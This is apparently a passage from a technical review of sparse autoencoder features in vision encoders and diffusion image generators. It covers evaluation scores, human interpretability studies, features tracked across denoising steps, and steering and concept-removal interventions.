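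Larger dictionaries match labels better partly by chance, since even the untrained SAE's matches improved with size. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the untrained score. On COCO, the corrected matching score for CLIP rose until the dictionary had 512 to 1,024 features, then mostly levelled off. The response to edits rose over the same range, but then fell for the TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs did best at 2,048 features, though their scores were lower overall. On the bird images, the TopK SAE's matching score kept improving up to 2,048 features, but its response to edits peaked early and fell sharply.

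This is likely because a larger dictionary contains more narrow features, some of which match an attribute's labels by responding to things that usually appear with it. When FLUX.2 removes the ball from an image of a tennis match, a feature for tennis stays active. A narrow feature could also miss an attribute that appears in an unusual place. A feature for the spotted breast of one species might not respond when another species gains spots.

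The decline was milder with DINOv2, and the Matryoshka SAE on the bird images responded best at the largest sizes. Overfitting may also have contributed to the decline on the bird images, since CUB has only about 6,000 training images and the larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed test images less well. The largest dictionary had 4,096 features, which is small compared with most SAE studies, so these results can't establish the best size for other models.

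### Asking people to locate and describe features

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people understand features after studying them. Earlier studies had mostly asked participants which of two images activates a neuron. When Colin and colleagues repeated that test with uninformative images in place of the most strongly activating ones, participants were still right in 60.0% of trials for one model and 53.6% for another. Participants could sometimes rule out the wrong image because it resembled the examples of what the neuron does not respond to.

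The new study therefore used two tasks without answer choices. Participants saw nine of the images that most strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active on a new image, or described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

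The features came from TopK SAEs on the patches of six vision transformers. Colin and colleagues chose the features that mattered most for classifying the same 559 images, to make the comparison fair. A click scores 50 if the feature's activity there equals the image's average and 100 if it is the highest in the image. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the image regions that activate the feature, and the value expected by chance is 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions are.

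| Model | Trained on | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
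| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B did better than all four newer models of the same size on both tasks. Its lead in the click task depends partly on the method used to compute the heatmaps. With a second method it still came first, at 73.8, but DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) were close behind, and both were ahead of ViT-S (69.2).

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest click score and agreement. Confidence about what a feature represents is therefore weak evidence that the interpretation is right, which matters for any study that names features from the images that activate them most strongly.

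Features were easier to understand in models where activity was concentrated in small areas. A measure of this concentration had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score, though both come from the same heatmaps. It also correlated strongly with the plausibility of the descriptions. DINOv3's training encourages local features, which may be why it did better than DINOv2.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on other tasks, and concluded that the two are largely independent. With six models, the study could detect only very strong correlations. All six correlations with image classification and segmentation were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so a trade-off remains possible.

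### Which scores to trust, and for what

The monosemanticity score is useful for sorting the features of one SAE so that people can look at the most coherent ones first, but it is a poor way to choose between SAEs, especially if they differ in sparsity. A high description score is good evidence that a description captures at least part of what a feature responds to, but a low one may reflect bad captions. Label matching is informative when researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE, though only for concepts that someone has labelled. Edited images give stronger evidence that a feature follows an attribute rather than its usual surroundings. Tests like those of Colin and colleagues are the best way to find out whether people understand a feature, but they require thousands of responses.

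Assumption 2, that good reconstruction at low L0 means good features, is only partly right. Sparsity helps up to a point. When Klotz and colleagues varied the number of active features in a TopK SAE from 8 to 128, label matching worked well at 16 to 32 and got much worse above that. Better reconstruction often came with less interpretable features. Pach and colleagues found that going from 1 to 50 active features raised explained variance from 31% to 75% but made the features less monosemantic. Colin and colleagues used 38 active features in every SAE, and the one for SigLIP explained the most variance (90%) but had the second-lowest click score. The SAEs for ViT-B and ViT-S both explained about 72%, yet their click scores differed by almost six points. Reconstruction is therefore useful for detecting an SAE that has lost most of the activation, but not for ranking SAEs by interpretability.

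Assumption 5, that larger dictionaries give better features, holds better for the dictionary as a whole than for its individual features. A larger dictionary usually contains a greater number of coherent features and often matches labels better. But in CLIP the average feature became less coherent beyond an expansion factor of 4, and for most SAE designs the matched features responded less reliably to edits once the dictionary had more than about 1,000 features.

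## Following features through the denoising steps of image generators

A language model computes the activation for a given token once at each layer. A diffusion model computes new activations for every part of the picture at each denoising step, and the picture changes in between. It learns this task from images mixed with noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

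where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the balance between them. When the model generates an image, it starts near $\bar\alpha_t = 0$, where a patch of sky is almost pure noise, and ends near 1, where it is almost pure sky.

This gives a reason to doubt assumption 6, that one dictionary per layer is enough. A single dictionary might waste features on differences between steps, or the same feature might mean different things at early and late steps. *SAeUron* trains its SAEs on activations pooled from every step, without information about which step each came from. Other researchers have trained on a single step, trained a separate SAE for each step, or given the SAE the step as an extra input.

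### One-step features on longer runs

Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on SDXL Turbo generating images in one step, then applied them without further training to four-step SDXL Turbo and ordinary 20-step SDXL. On 100 generated images, the SAEs' explained variance stayed high throughout both denoising processes.

This test used their most accurate SAEs, which have 160 active features for activations of 1,280 numbers. Sparser dictionaries might transfer less well.

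They also compared the feature strengths at each step with those at the step before. The cosine similarity rose quickly and then stayed high for most of the process. However, a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so five such changes in the same direction could make the active features entirely different from those at the start.

Using the features to edit images from ordinary SDXL required one adjustment. SDXL runs each step twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two outputs:

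$$\hat\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

If an edit shifts the outputs with and without the prompt by the same amount $e$, the guided result shifts by only $e$. If it shifts only the output with the prompt, the result shifts by $w\,e$, where the guidance weight $w$ is often around 7. When Surkov and colleagues added a tiger-texture feature to both passes, no tiger texture appeared. It did appear when they added the feature only to the pass with the prompt, and the edit worked best when they also subtracted the feature from the pass without the prompt.

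Features learned from one-step diffusion transformers have also transferred to multi-step ones. Surkov and colleagues show examples of features from one-step FLUX.1 [schnell] changing images that the related FLUX.1 [dev] generates in 25 steps. Xu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the one-step SANA-Sprint to steer SANA, its multi-step teacher model. Successful steering is weaker evidence of transfer than high explained variance, because adding one feature's direction can have the intended effect even if the SAE reconstructs the multi-step model's activations poorly.

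### Giving the autoencoder the step

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, argue that an SAE needs to know the step because the distribution of activations changes so much. They studied PixArt, a diffusion transformer, and adjusted each activation $x$ before encoding it:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot \big(1 + \text{scale}(t)\big) + \text{shift}(t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each coordinate has its own multiplier. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at an early step, but a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at a late one. Multiplying by 0.5 and then subtracting 5 at the early step gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as does multiplying by 2 and then subtracting 4 at the late step, so the same encoder can handle both. PixArt already adjusts its activations in this way, so Huang and colleagues used PixArt's learned values as the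 starting point.

The main benefit was faster training. The final improvement was modest. Squared error on validation data, averaged over 28 layers, fell 17%, from 0.0123 to 0.0102. These SAEs had 16 features per activation dimension with 5% of them active, or about 0.8 active features per dimension. A sparser SAE might depend more on being given the denoising step.

Some of the benefit may come from centring rather than from the step itself. The plain SAE in this comparison doesn't subtract a bias before encoding the activation, while the shift in *TIDE* can remove the mean from the start of training. Simon and colleagues found that removing the mean alone can make a large difference. A plain SAE with one fixed centre for all steps would be a useful control.

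Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, used the same formula for transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. They worked with FLUX.1 [schnell], which generates an image in four steps and processes image patches and prompt tokens in separate streams in its first 19 blocks. A small network computes the scale and shift from the step. Both are initially zero, so the transcoder starts as an ordinary one. Only the encoder receives the step, so each feature has the same output direction at every step.

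To test whether the step was needed, Mazur and colleagues retrained the transcoders for two layers without it:

| Stream and layer | Variance unexplained, with step | Variance unexplained, without step | Active features, with step | Active features, without step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, layer 6 | 28.3% | 30.6% | 138 | 126 |
| Image, layer 12 | 28.7% | 28.7% | 192 | 202 |
| Text, layer 6 | 0.88% | 1.74% | – | slightly more |
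| Text, layer 12 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 23 | 109 |

The step made almost no difference for the image stream. For the text stream, leaving it out doubled the error at layer 6 and required almost five times as many active features at layer 12. Even the doubled error was under 2% of the variance.

The MLP receives no separate signal for the step, so its input must contain all the information it uses. Supplying the step therefore makes that information easier for a sparse encoder to use. The step may matter more for text because the prompt stays the same throughout generation. FLUX.1 also pads every prompt to 512 tokens, and most of the text activations in training came from this padding. At those positions, the step could account for much of the variation.

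### Why the results differ

The findings conflict less than they seem to. Surkov and colleagues measured only image positions, because SDXL's U-Net has no text stream. Mazur and colleagues also found that conditioning on the denoising step barely helped at image positions, and the gain in *TIDE* was modest. The strongest evidence for conditioning comes from text positions.

The tests also differ in difficulty. Mazur and colleagues trained on all four steps and tested whether the transcoder needed information about which step it was processing. Surkov and colleagues trained an SAE on one step and tested it on steps not used in its training. This may have worked partly because SDXL Turbo was distilled from SDXL, meaning it was trained to imitate the slower model. SDXL Turbo has to turn noise into a finished image in one pass, so its activations may cover much of what SDXL does over 20 steps.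 It also began as a copy of SDXL, which may have kept the directions of many features similar.

Transfer may also depend on where the denoising step enters the model. In PixArt and FLUX.1, the step rescales the activations inside every transformer block. In SDXL, it enters through the convolutional parts between the transformer blocks. Surkov and colleagues also reconstructed only the change that each block makes, which may vary less between steps than the full activation. This difference can't fully explain transfer, because Xu and colleagues steered SANA with SAEs trained on full activations.

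The result also depends on the measure used. At layer 12 of the text stream, the error was the same with and without the step, and only the number of active features differed. Explained variance needs a baseline for each step, because some steps are harder to reconstruct than others. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs with 20 active features for three steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one block, these explained 60.5% of the variance at the first step, 45.1% in the middle and 44.8% at the end. A transferred SAE that does worse at a late step should therefore be compared with an SAE trained on that step, since the activations there may simply be harder to reconstruct.

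### When layout and style become fixed

Tinaz and colleagues used their separate dictionaries to study when a picture takes shape over 50 steps. They first tested how early the features reveal where objects will be:

1. They generated 40,000 images and used other models to outline and name the objects in them.
2. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped enough with the object.
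3. For a new image, they took the strongest features at each position and combined the word vectors of their labels.
4. They marked the positions that best matched a noun in the prompt, and compared this area with the object in the finished image.

They scored the match by dividing the area the two regions share by the area they cover together. At the first step, the score was about 0.26 in the U-Net's middle block, which has a grid of only 8 × 8. If the two regions were the same size, about 41% of each would overlap the other. The score had mostly levelled off by the middle of the process.

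Early prediction is possible because the starting noise and the prompt determine the final image in the sampler's usual form. The result shows that some information about that image can already be read from the features during the first pass. But objects are often near the centre, so some of the score may reflect typical layouts. Comparing the predictions with objects in unrelated images would show how much of it does.

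Tinaz and colleagues then changed features at different stages of denoising. To move an object, they strengthened its features in one quarter of the image and weakened them elsewhere. To change the style or setting, they strengthened a single feature across the whole image, either the one for cartoons, the one for paintings, or the one for sea and sand.

| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Similarity to the target style or setting rose | Average rise in similarity | Visible change (LPIPS) |
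|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Edits at early denoising steps could move objects, edits at middle steps were best for changing style, and edits at final steps mostly changed small textures. An object would be in the chosen quarter of the image 25% of the time by chance. LPIPS measures how different two images look, and the similarity scores come from CLIP. The 78% for final edits looks high only because any rise in similarity, however small, counts as a success.

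One weakness of the layout comparison is that Tinaz and colleagues set the strength to 4,000 for early edits, 400 for middle ones and 1,000 for final ones. Stronger middle edits might have moved more objects, although the ones they tried already distorted the image. The style result is more convincing because the settings were similar and they also tried a wide range of strengths for the cartoon feature.

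Another weakness comes from using separate dictionaries. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features at the middle step, then looked for features with similar labels at the other two. Early style edits may have failed partly because the matched features didn't represent style.

Results from other models support the general order. In FLUX.1 [schnell], Mazur and colleagues found that suppressing a group of text features for cats during the first two of the four steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. They also traced how much earlier parts of the model contributed to 20 image features. The text stream's share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text stream still contributed about 36% at the end, so the timing differs between models.

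A feature can therefore describe the image well at a step where changing it has little effect. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the features showed the layout most accurately at the end of denoising, when editing them could no longer move anything in the image.

### One dictionary for four blocks and 50 steps

Lei and Yao designed *SharedSAE* to follow the same feature across both blocks and denoising steps. It uses one dictionary of 10,240 features, with 20 active at each position, for four blocks of SDXL and all 50 steps. The blocks are down.2.1 on the U-Net's downsampling path, mid.0 at its coarsest level, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 on its upsampling path.

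*SharedSAE* first divides each block's activations by their typical size, so that blocks with large activations don't dominate training. A small adapter $A_b$ then makes the activations of block $b$ more similar to those of the others. The strengths before TopK are

$$u = E\big(A_b(\tilde x) - \beta_x\big) + \beta_z + \phi_t(t) + \phi_{b,t}(b,t),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the rescaled activation, $E$ is the shared encoder, and $\beta_x$ and $\beta_z$ are learned biases. The term $\phi_t(t)$ makes each feature easier or harder to activate at a given step. The last term adds a correction for each combination of block and step, which training keeps small. In *TIDE*, by contrast, the step changes the input to the encoder.

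Lei and Yao compared *SharedSAE* with the separate one-step SAEs for SDXL Turbo. The table shows the share of variance unexplained, and the last column adds the results that Surkov and colleagues reported for their own SAEs with 20 active features:

| Block | *SharedSAE*, 50 steps | Separate SAEs, one step, measured by Lei and Yao | Separate SAEs, one step, measured by Surkov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
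| down.2.1 | 0.403 | 0.557 | 0.212 |
| mid.0 | 0.455 | 0.533 | 0.335 |
| up.0.0 | 0.364 | 0.458 | 0.294 |
| up.0.1 | 0.379 | 0.420 | 0.258 |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.492 | 0.275 |

The main result is 0.400 against 0.492, with 73% fewer parameters. But the two SAEs reconstructed activations from different models running for different numbers of steps, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing a dictionary improves reconstruction. There is also reason to doubt the baseline, because the SAEs in the last column had half as many features as the ones Lei and Yao tested, yet left much less variance unexplained. Differences in the prompts, the number of active features or the way variance was calculated could explain this. A fair test would train a separate SAE for each block on the same 50-step activations, with the same number of active features.

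Removing parts of *SharedSAE* gives limited evidence about what each contributes. Without the adapters, the dictionary's effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions it covers, fell from 433 to 187. Without information about the step, the top ten features for a concept became slightly less consistent between parts of the denoising process, with an overlap of 0.720 instead of 0.735. This overlap doesn't measure reconstruction. The random starting noise had a larger effect on consistency. Overlap between seeds was only 0.525, compared with 0.737 for the one-step SAEs, so Lei and Yao averaged over several seeds when choosing features.

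The shared dictionary also showed gradual changes that comparisons of neighbouring steps can miss. In down.2.1, the overlap between a concept's current top five features and those at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising. The overlap also fell in the other three blocks.

For most concepts, down.2.1 remained the most active block, but its share of the activity generally fell while those of mid.0 and up.0.1 grew. A block's share can grow without the block becoming more active. If activity in three blocks changes from 6, 2 and 2 to 3, 2 and 2, the second and third blocks' shares rise from 20% to 29%. Lei and Yao also show individual features for trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes that rise in up.0.1 as others fade in down.2.1, which is better evidence that activity shifts between blocks. Surkov and colleagues similarly found, by editing SDXL during different parts of a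 25-step run, that features in up.0.1 started to have an effect later than those in down.2.1.

Even with a shared dictionary, each denoising step has its own list of feature strengths, and following a feature means comparing these lists. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) instead encodes the whole denoising process at once, so each feature has its own time course. The dictionary then has separate entries for a feature that fades early and one that appears late, even if both concern the same object.

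## Interventions on image models

A feature can be active on every tiger in a dataset without affecting how a generator draws tigers. Top examples, labels and written descriptions can't rule this out, because they only relate a feature to the inputs that activate it. An intervention changes only the feature while the model runs, so any difference in the output comes from that change. This is why Bricken and colleagues counted sensible intervention effects as independent evidence for a feature.

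Interventions test a direction at a strength the researcher chooses, and a strong intervention can create activations that the model never produces on its own. The model's response to these activations may reveal little about how it normally works.

### Adding and removing a feature

An image generator has a separate activation for each cell of a grid, so researchers can edit just one part of a picture. Surkov and colleagues use the usual steering formula with a separate amount for each cell:

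$$x_p' = x_p + a_p v_i,$$

where $a_p$ is the amount of feature $i$ to add at cell $p$. In one example they added a tiger-texture feature across a pirate's face, with $a_p$ positive on the face and zero elsewhere. A negative $a_p$ suppresses a feature. Setting it to minus the feature's own strength removes exactly what the SAE found there, but some of their illustrations subtract six times that much.

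In ordinary SDXL, adding a feature to both the prompted and unprompted passes largely cancels its effect, and Surkov and colleagues found that doubling the strength didn't fix this. Guidance amplifies the difference between the two passes, so an edit works best if it widens that difference. With a guidance weight of 7, an edit that shifts the prompted output by $e$ shifts the guided result by $7e$. If the output responds in proportion to the edit, subtracting the feature in the unprompted pass adds another $6e$, for a total of $13e$.

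### Transferring features between paired prompts

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark, RIEBench, to measure the effects of such edits on SDXL Turbo:

1. They generated two images from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bunny with big eyes and a pig with big eyes.
2. A segmentation model outlined the bunny and the pig.
3. They ranked the features by how much more of the total activity they account for in the pig than in the bunny.
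4. They generated the bunny image again, adding the highest-ranked features where the pig had been and subtracting the lowest-ranked ones where the bunny was.

If $s_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ inside an outline, the ranking score is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{s_i^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_i^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{bunny}}}.$$

The benchmark has 296 such pairs in nine categories: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. A good edit makes the image more similar to the pig prompt (measured by CLIP) while changing the original image little (measured by LPIPS). Transferring more features usually increases both the similarity and the change, so a fair way to compare methods is by how much similarity they gain for a given amount of change.

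By this standard, SAE features did better than both neurons and plain activation steering in every category except deleting objects. Attempts to delete an object often just moved it to another part of the picture. This is not surprising, because the edit suppresses the object only where it originally stood and the prompt still mentions it.

Plain steering replaces the bunny's whole activation with the pig's, without using an SAE, and Surkov and colleagues found it highly effective. As they transferred more SAE features at normal strength, their edit approached plain steering, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. The SAE's advantage is therefore that it can transfer only part of the difference between two images.

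Surkov and colleagues tested whether features do what their names suggest, which RIEBench doesn't test because it selects features by comparing activations and never uses their names. GPT-4o described the features of one block, down.2.1, from the images that activate them. The researchers then generated images from an empty prompt with only one of the block's features switched on, and compared each image with the feature's description. The average CLIP similarity was 0.19, compared with 0.12 for random images, 0.21 for the feature's top examples and 0.25 for images generated with the description as the prompt. Switching on a single feature thus closed slightly more than half the gap in similarity between random images and images generated from the description. GPT-4o had not seen the single-feature images when it described the features, so this is good evidence for the names in that block.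 Its descriptions for the other three blocks were too poor to use.

### The roles of the blocks

Surkov and colleagues also used interventions to work out what each block contributes. They strengthened or weakened features and measured how much the image's colours changed where those features were active and where they were not. The largest possible colour change on their measure is 765.

| Block | Change where active | Change elsewhere | Apparent role |
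|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 148 | 116 | Composition |
| mid.0 | 69 | 32 | Unclear |
| up.0.0 | 105 | 38 | Local details |
| up.0.1 | 125 | 27 | Colour, texture and style |

These figures are for the strongest suppression. The original table's caption lists the two columns in the opposite order, but the text describes larger effects inside the active area, so the caption is probably wrong.

Features of down.2.1 change the whole picture, while those of up.0.1 can recolour one region and leave the rest nearly intact. The benchmark partly supports these roles. Most of the features selected by its ranking for edits to colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, and most of those for the other categories came from up.0.0. Few came from down.2.1, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because that block had strong effects when they edited images by hand. One possible reason is that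 the paired images share their starting noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions may differ little. How often a block's features are selected also doesn't measure how much they change the image.

### FLUX.1 and the influence of the prompt

Shabalin and colleagues tested both the descriptions and the effects of features in FLUX.1. They painted each feature's active areas blue in a set of images and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for one explanation that covered the whole set. Gemini then judged whether other images fitted the explanation. SAE features scored higher than neurons on average, although a few neurons scored extremely well.

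A much simpler dictionary scored about as well as the SAE. Its entries are activations stored directly from the data, and the method adds a new one whenever the existing entries reconstruct an activation poorly. A high description score is therefore weak evidence that SAE training has found special directions. When Shabalin and colleagues looked at the features, they saw a difference that the score doesn't capture. Stored activations tended to represent colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces.

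Adding a feature often had the effect its top examples suggested, but only if the prompt already suited it. A feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Suppressing features removed only small details. Steering at all seven denoising steps caused visible artefacts, so Shabalin and colleagues steered only at the first five.

They suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect if it doesn't relate to what earlier layers have already built. The number of layers edited could also matter. In their FLUX.1 examples, Surkov and colleagues added the feature to the output of every layer from 18 onwards and reported high-quality results. Shabalin and colleagues added it only at the layer where they had trained the SAE, so later layers had more opportunity to override it.

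Olson and colleagues instead edited the representation of the prompt, using an SAE trained on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They kept the roughly 10% of features that were active on descriptive words, steered with each one, and asked a vision-language model what had changed. They named each feature after its effect on the images, not its top examples. On new images, the average similarity between the steered image and its prompt was 0.216, rising to 0.228 when they added the feature's name to the prompt. The effects are consistent enough to detect, but the rise is small. A check on unsteered images would show whether adding the name raises similarity even without steering. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, was much harder to steer.

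### Choosing a feature from a text query

To find a feature for editing, Xu and colleagues start from a query such as "red dress". They use SigLIP 2, which represents images and text in the same space, to embed the 64 image patches that most strongly activate each feature. They then choose the feature whose average embedding is closest to that of the query. Because this feature may represent dresses of any color, they also tried subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and matching features to the difference.

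Their benchmark has 100 target attributes, each with ten prompts, some of which specify a conflicting attribute. They added one feature inside the object's outline and measured how much more similar that region became to the query. For comparison, they used a dense direction, the difference between the activations for the original image and for an image generated from the desired prompt. The table gives the average gain for 15 SAEs, multiplied by 1,000:

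| Model | Match to the full query | Match to the difference | Dense direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 |

With the better matching method, a single feature achieved 69% to 82% of the dense direction's gain on average, and up to 86% with the best SAE, even though the method has no access to the desired image.

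The gains are probably somewhat inflated. Xu and colleagues chose the best strength for each case using the same score they report, and they used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to evaluate the results. Even a useless direction would probably show some gain with this procedure, but the main comparison doesn't include a random direction to measure how much.

Editing with a single feature was also no more local than editing with the dense direction. On SANA-Sprint, the single feature changed the area outside the outline slightly more. In one example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change outside the outline without making the dress any redder.

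The dead features discussed earlier limit this kind of steering because the search can only find features that activate often enough to have examples. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, centring the activations improved the average gain in 22 of 24 comparisons. It didn't consistently help TopK SAEs, which already had more than 12,000 features available to the search.

### Removing a concept

A more practical use of interventions is to stop a generator from drawing something. Many methods do this by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. *SAeUron* leaves the weights unchanged and suppresses SAE features during generation. It ranks features by the same kind of score as RIEBench, comparing images of the unwanted concept with images of other concepts, and then changes the strength $z_i$ of each selected feature to

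$$\tilde z_i = \gamma\, \bar\mu_i\, z_i,$$

where $\bar\mu_i$ is the feature's average strength on the concept and $\gamma$ is negative. Suppose a feature has a strength of 2, its average is 0.5 and $\gamma = -10$. Its new strength is −10. An SAE feature normally can't go below zero, so this does much more than switch the feature off.

*SAeUron* reports state-of-the-art results on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of objects drawn in many artistic styles. Its method makes generation take about 10% longer. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, tested SAeUron's feature selection method on SDXL Turbo, using 20 objects in 50 styles. He compared it with a method that needs less compute, which ranks features only within the object's outline and uses linear classifiers to decide how many to keep. For each method, he set the intervention strength either by generating and scoring many images or automatically from stored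 activations.

| Features chosen by | Strength set by | Object no longer recognised | Other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAeUron* | Image search | 93.7% | 98.3% |
| *SAeUron* | Stored activations | 72.2% | 97.8% |
| *ESSI* | Image search | 82.7% | 99.5% |
| *ESSI* | Stored activations | 67.6% | 99.0% |

*SAeUron*'s features removed objects best, but finding them took about 9,000 times as much computation. Much of *SAeUron*'s success depends on tuning the strength of the intervention, and the search used the same 50 styles as the test.

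The first score counts an object as removed if a classifier no longer recognises it, so an edit that ruins the picture also counts as a success. The second score misses this damage because it uses images of other objects, on which the suppressed features are mostly inactive. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli et al., 2026) found that SAE features located objects reliably, but that editing the features often pushed activations outside their normal range and caused severe artefacts. Using the features only to detect the object, and then replacing the activations, gave much cleaner results. The large negative strengths in *SAeUron*'s rule could cause the same kind of damage.

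Other limits come from how concepts are distributed across the SAE's features. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) found that churches and parachutes involve more features than nudity or Van Gogh's style, and that parachutes were harder to remove. Suppressing nudity sometimes removed the whole person, although a milder edit helped. When two concepts share features, suppressing one weakens the other. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tries to prevent this by training the SAE to keep the activity patterns of different concepts separate. *SAeUron* was less accurate on concepts missing from the SAE's training data.

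An edit made during generation also disappears if someone runs the model without the SAE. *PEAK* (2026) instead uses SAE features to guide changes to the weights, so the removal persists but cannot be switched off.

### Steering image encoders

An image encoder draws nothing, so researchers measure how an edit changes its classifications. Joseph and colleagues set one CLIP feature to a high value on every patch and observed how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score adds up the squared changes:

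$$S = \sum_{w} (\tilde P_w - P_w)^2.$$

A feature that moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words scores about $1/n$, so the threshold of 0.10 admits features that concentrate it on roughly ten words or fewer. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features (11%) passed, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. Across the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features passed. Most features therefore had a weak or diffuse effect on the output, at least on their own and with this vocabulary.

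Similar shares of neurons and SAE features were steerable. A quarter of the features reached about 550 words, while a quarter of the neurons reached about 50. Joseph and colleagues treat this as a major advantage for SAEs, but the comparison includes 64 times as many features as neurons, so the average neuron reached more new words than the average feature. The score also doesn't check whether a name fits a feature, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promotes two words for the same thing.

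Their practical tests are more persuasive. CLIP can misclassify a photograph if someone writes the name of another object on it. Joseph and colleagues found features that are more active on images with such writing, then added features with similar directions to the group. They suppressed all 495, about 1% of the dictionary. Accuracy on three sets of these attacks rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points. An existing defence that edits the text input reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same sets. Combining the two methods gave 88% on the last set.

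Gains on two tests of misleading correlations were smaller. Suppressing features for blond hair, at the best of twelve layers, raised gender classification accuracy on the worst-performing group of celebrity photographs from 77.8% to 81.1%. These percentages fit a group of 180 photographs, so the gain would be six more correct answers. For photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 22.4% to 24.6%. Accepting some loss of accuracy on the other groups raised these results to 86.7% and 36.6%. Suppressing neurons instead of features had almost no effect.

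Edits to an encoder can also affect a larger system that uses it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues steered the text that LLaVA wrote about an image by changing SAE features in CLIP, without changing LLaVA. The language model therefore responds to these directions, although the SAE was trained without using the language model's output.

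### Steering without names or labels

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, improved CLIP's classifications without choosing any feature by name. They strengthened all the active features of an image by the same factor and added the resulting change to the original activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha(\hat x - b) = x + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha(\hat x - x).$$

Here $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction, $b$ is its bias, which is close to the average activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They then rescaled the result to its original length. The table gives accuracy for one CLIP model:

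| Dataset | CLIP | SAE reconstruction | All features strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 48.1% | 52.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6% | 36.3% | 58.1% |

The gains are real, but they are weak evidence that the features contribute to them. As the equation shows, the method moves each image's activation away from the average and adds some reconstruction error. With a perfect SAE, there would be no error, and knowing the average would be enough to make the same edit. Moving the activation away from the average without an SAE would test whether the dictionary contributes anything.

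The error term can reduce accuracy. An SAE trained on these three datasets together lowered accuracy on aircraft from 24.9% to 18.6%, while one trained on aircraft raised it to 27.7%. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore skip the edit when an image's reconstruction error is too high, which prevented most of the losses but also some of the gains.

Another experiment strengthened only selected features, using similar images to decide which ones matter. With the true labels of those images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 82.0%. But a direction computed from the same images without an SAE reached 81.9%, and it outperformed the SAE method on Tiny-ImageNet. As with RIEBench, much of the benefit comes from having good examples of the desired change.

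### When effects match names

Assumption 7 is that adding a feature produces the effect its name suggests. This is true of many features, but not reliably enough to assume. A feature's name usually describes what activates it, which depends on the encoder. The effect of adding it depends on the feature's direction and on what later layers do with it. Xu and colleagues note that research on language models also distinguishes features that respond to a concept from those that produce it.

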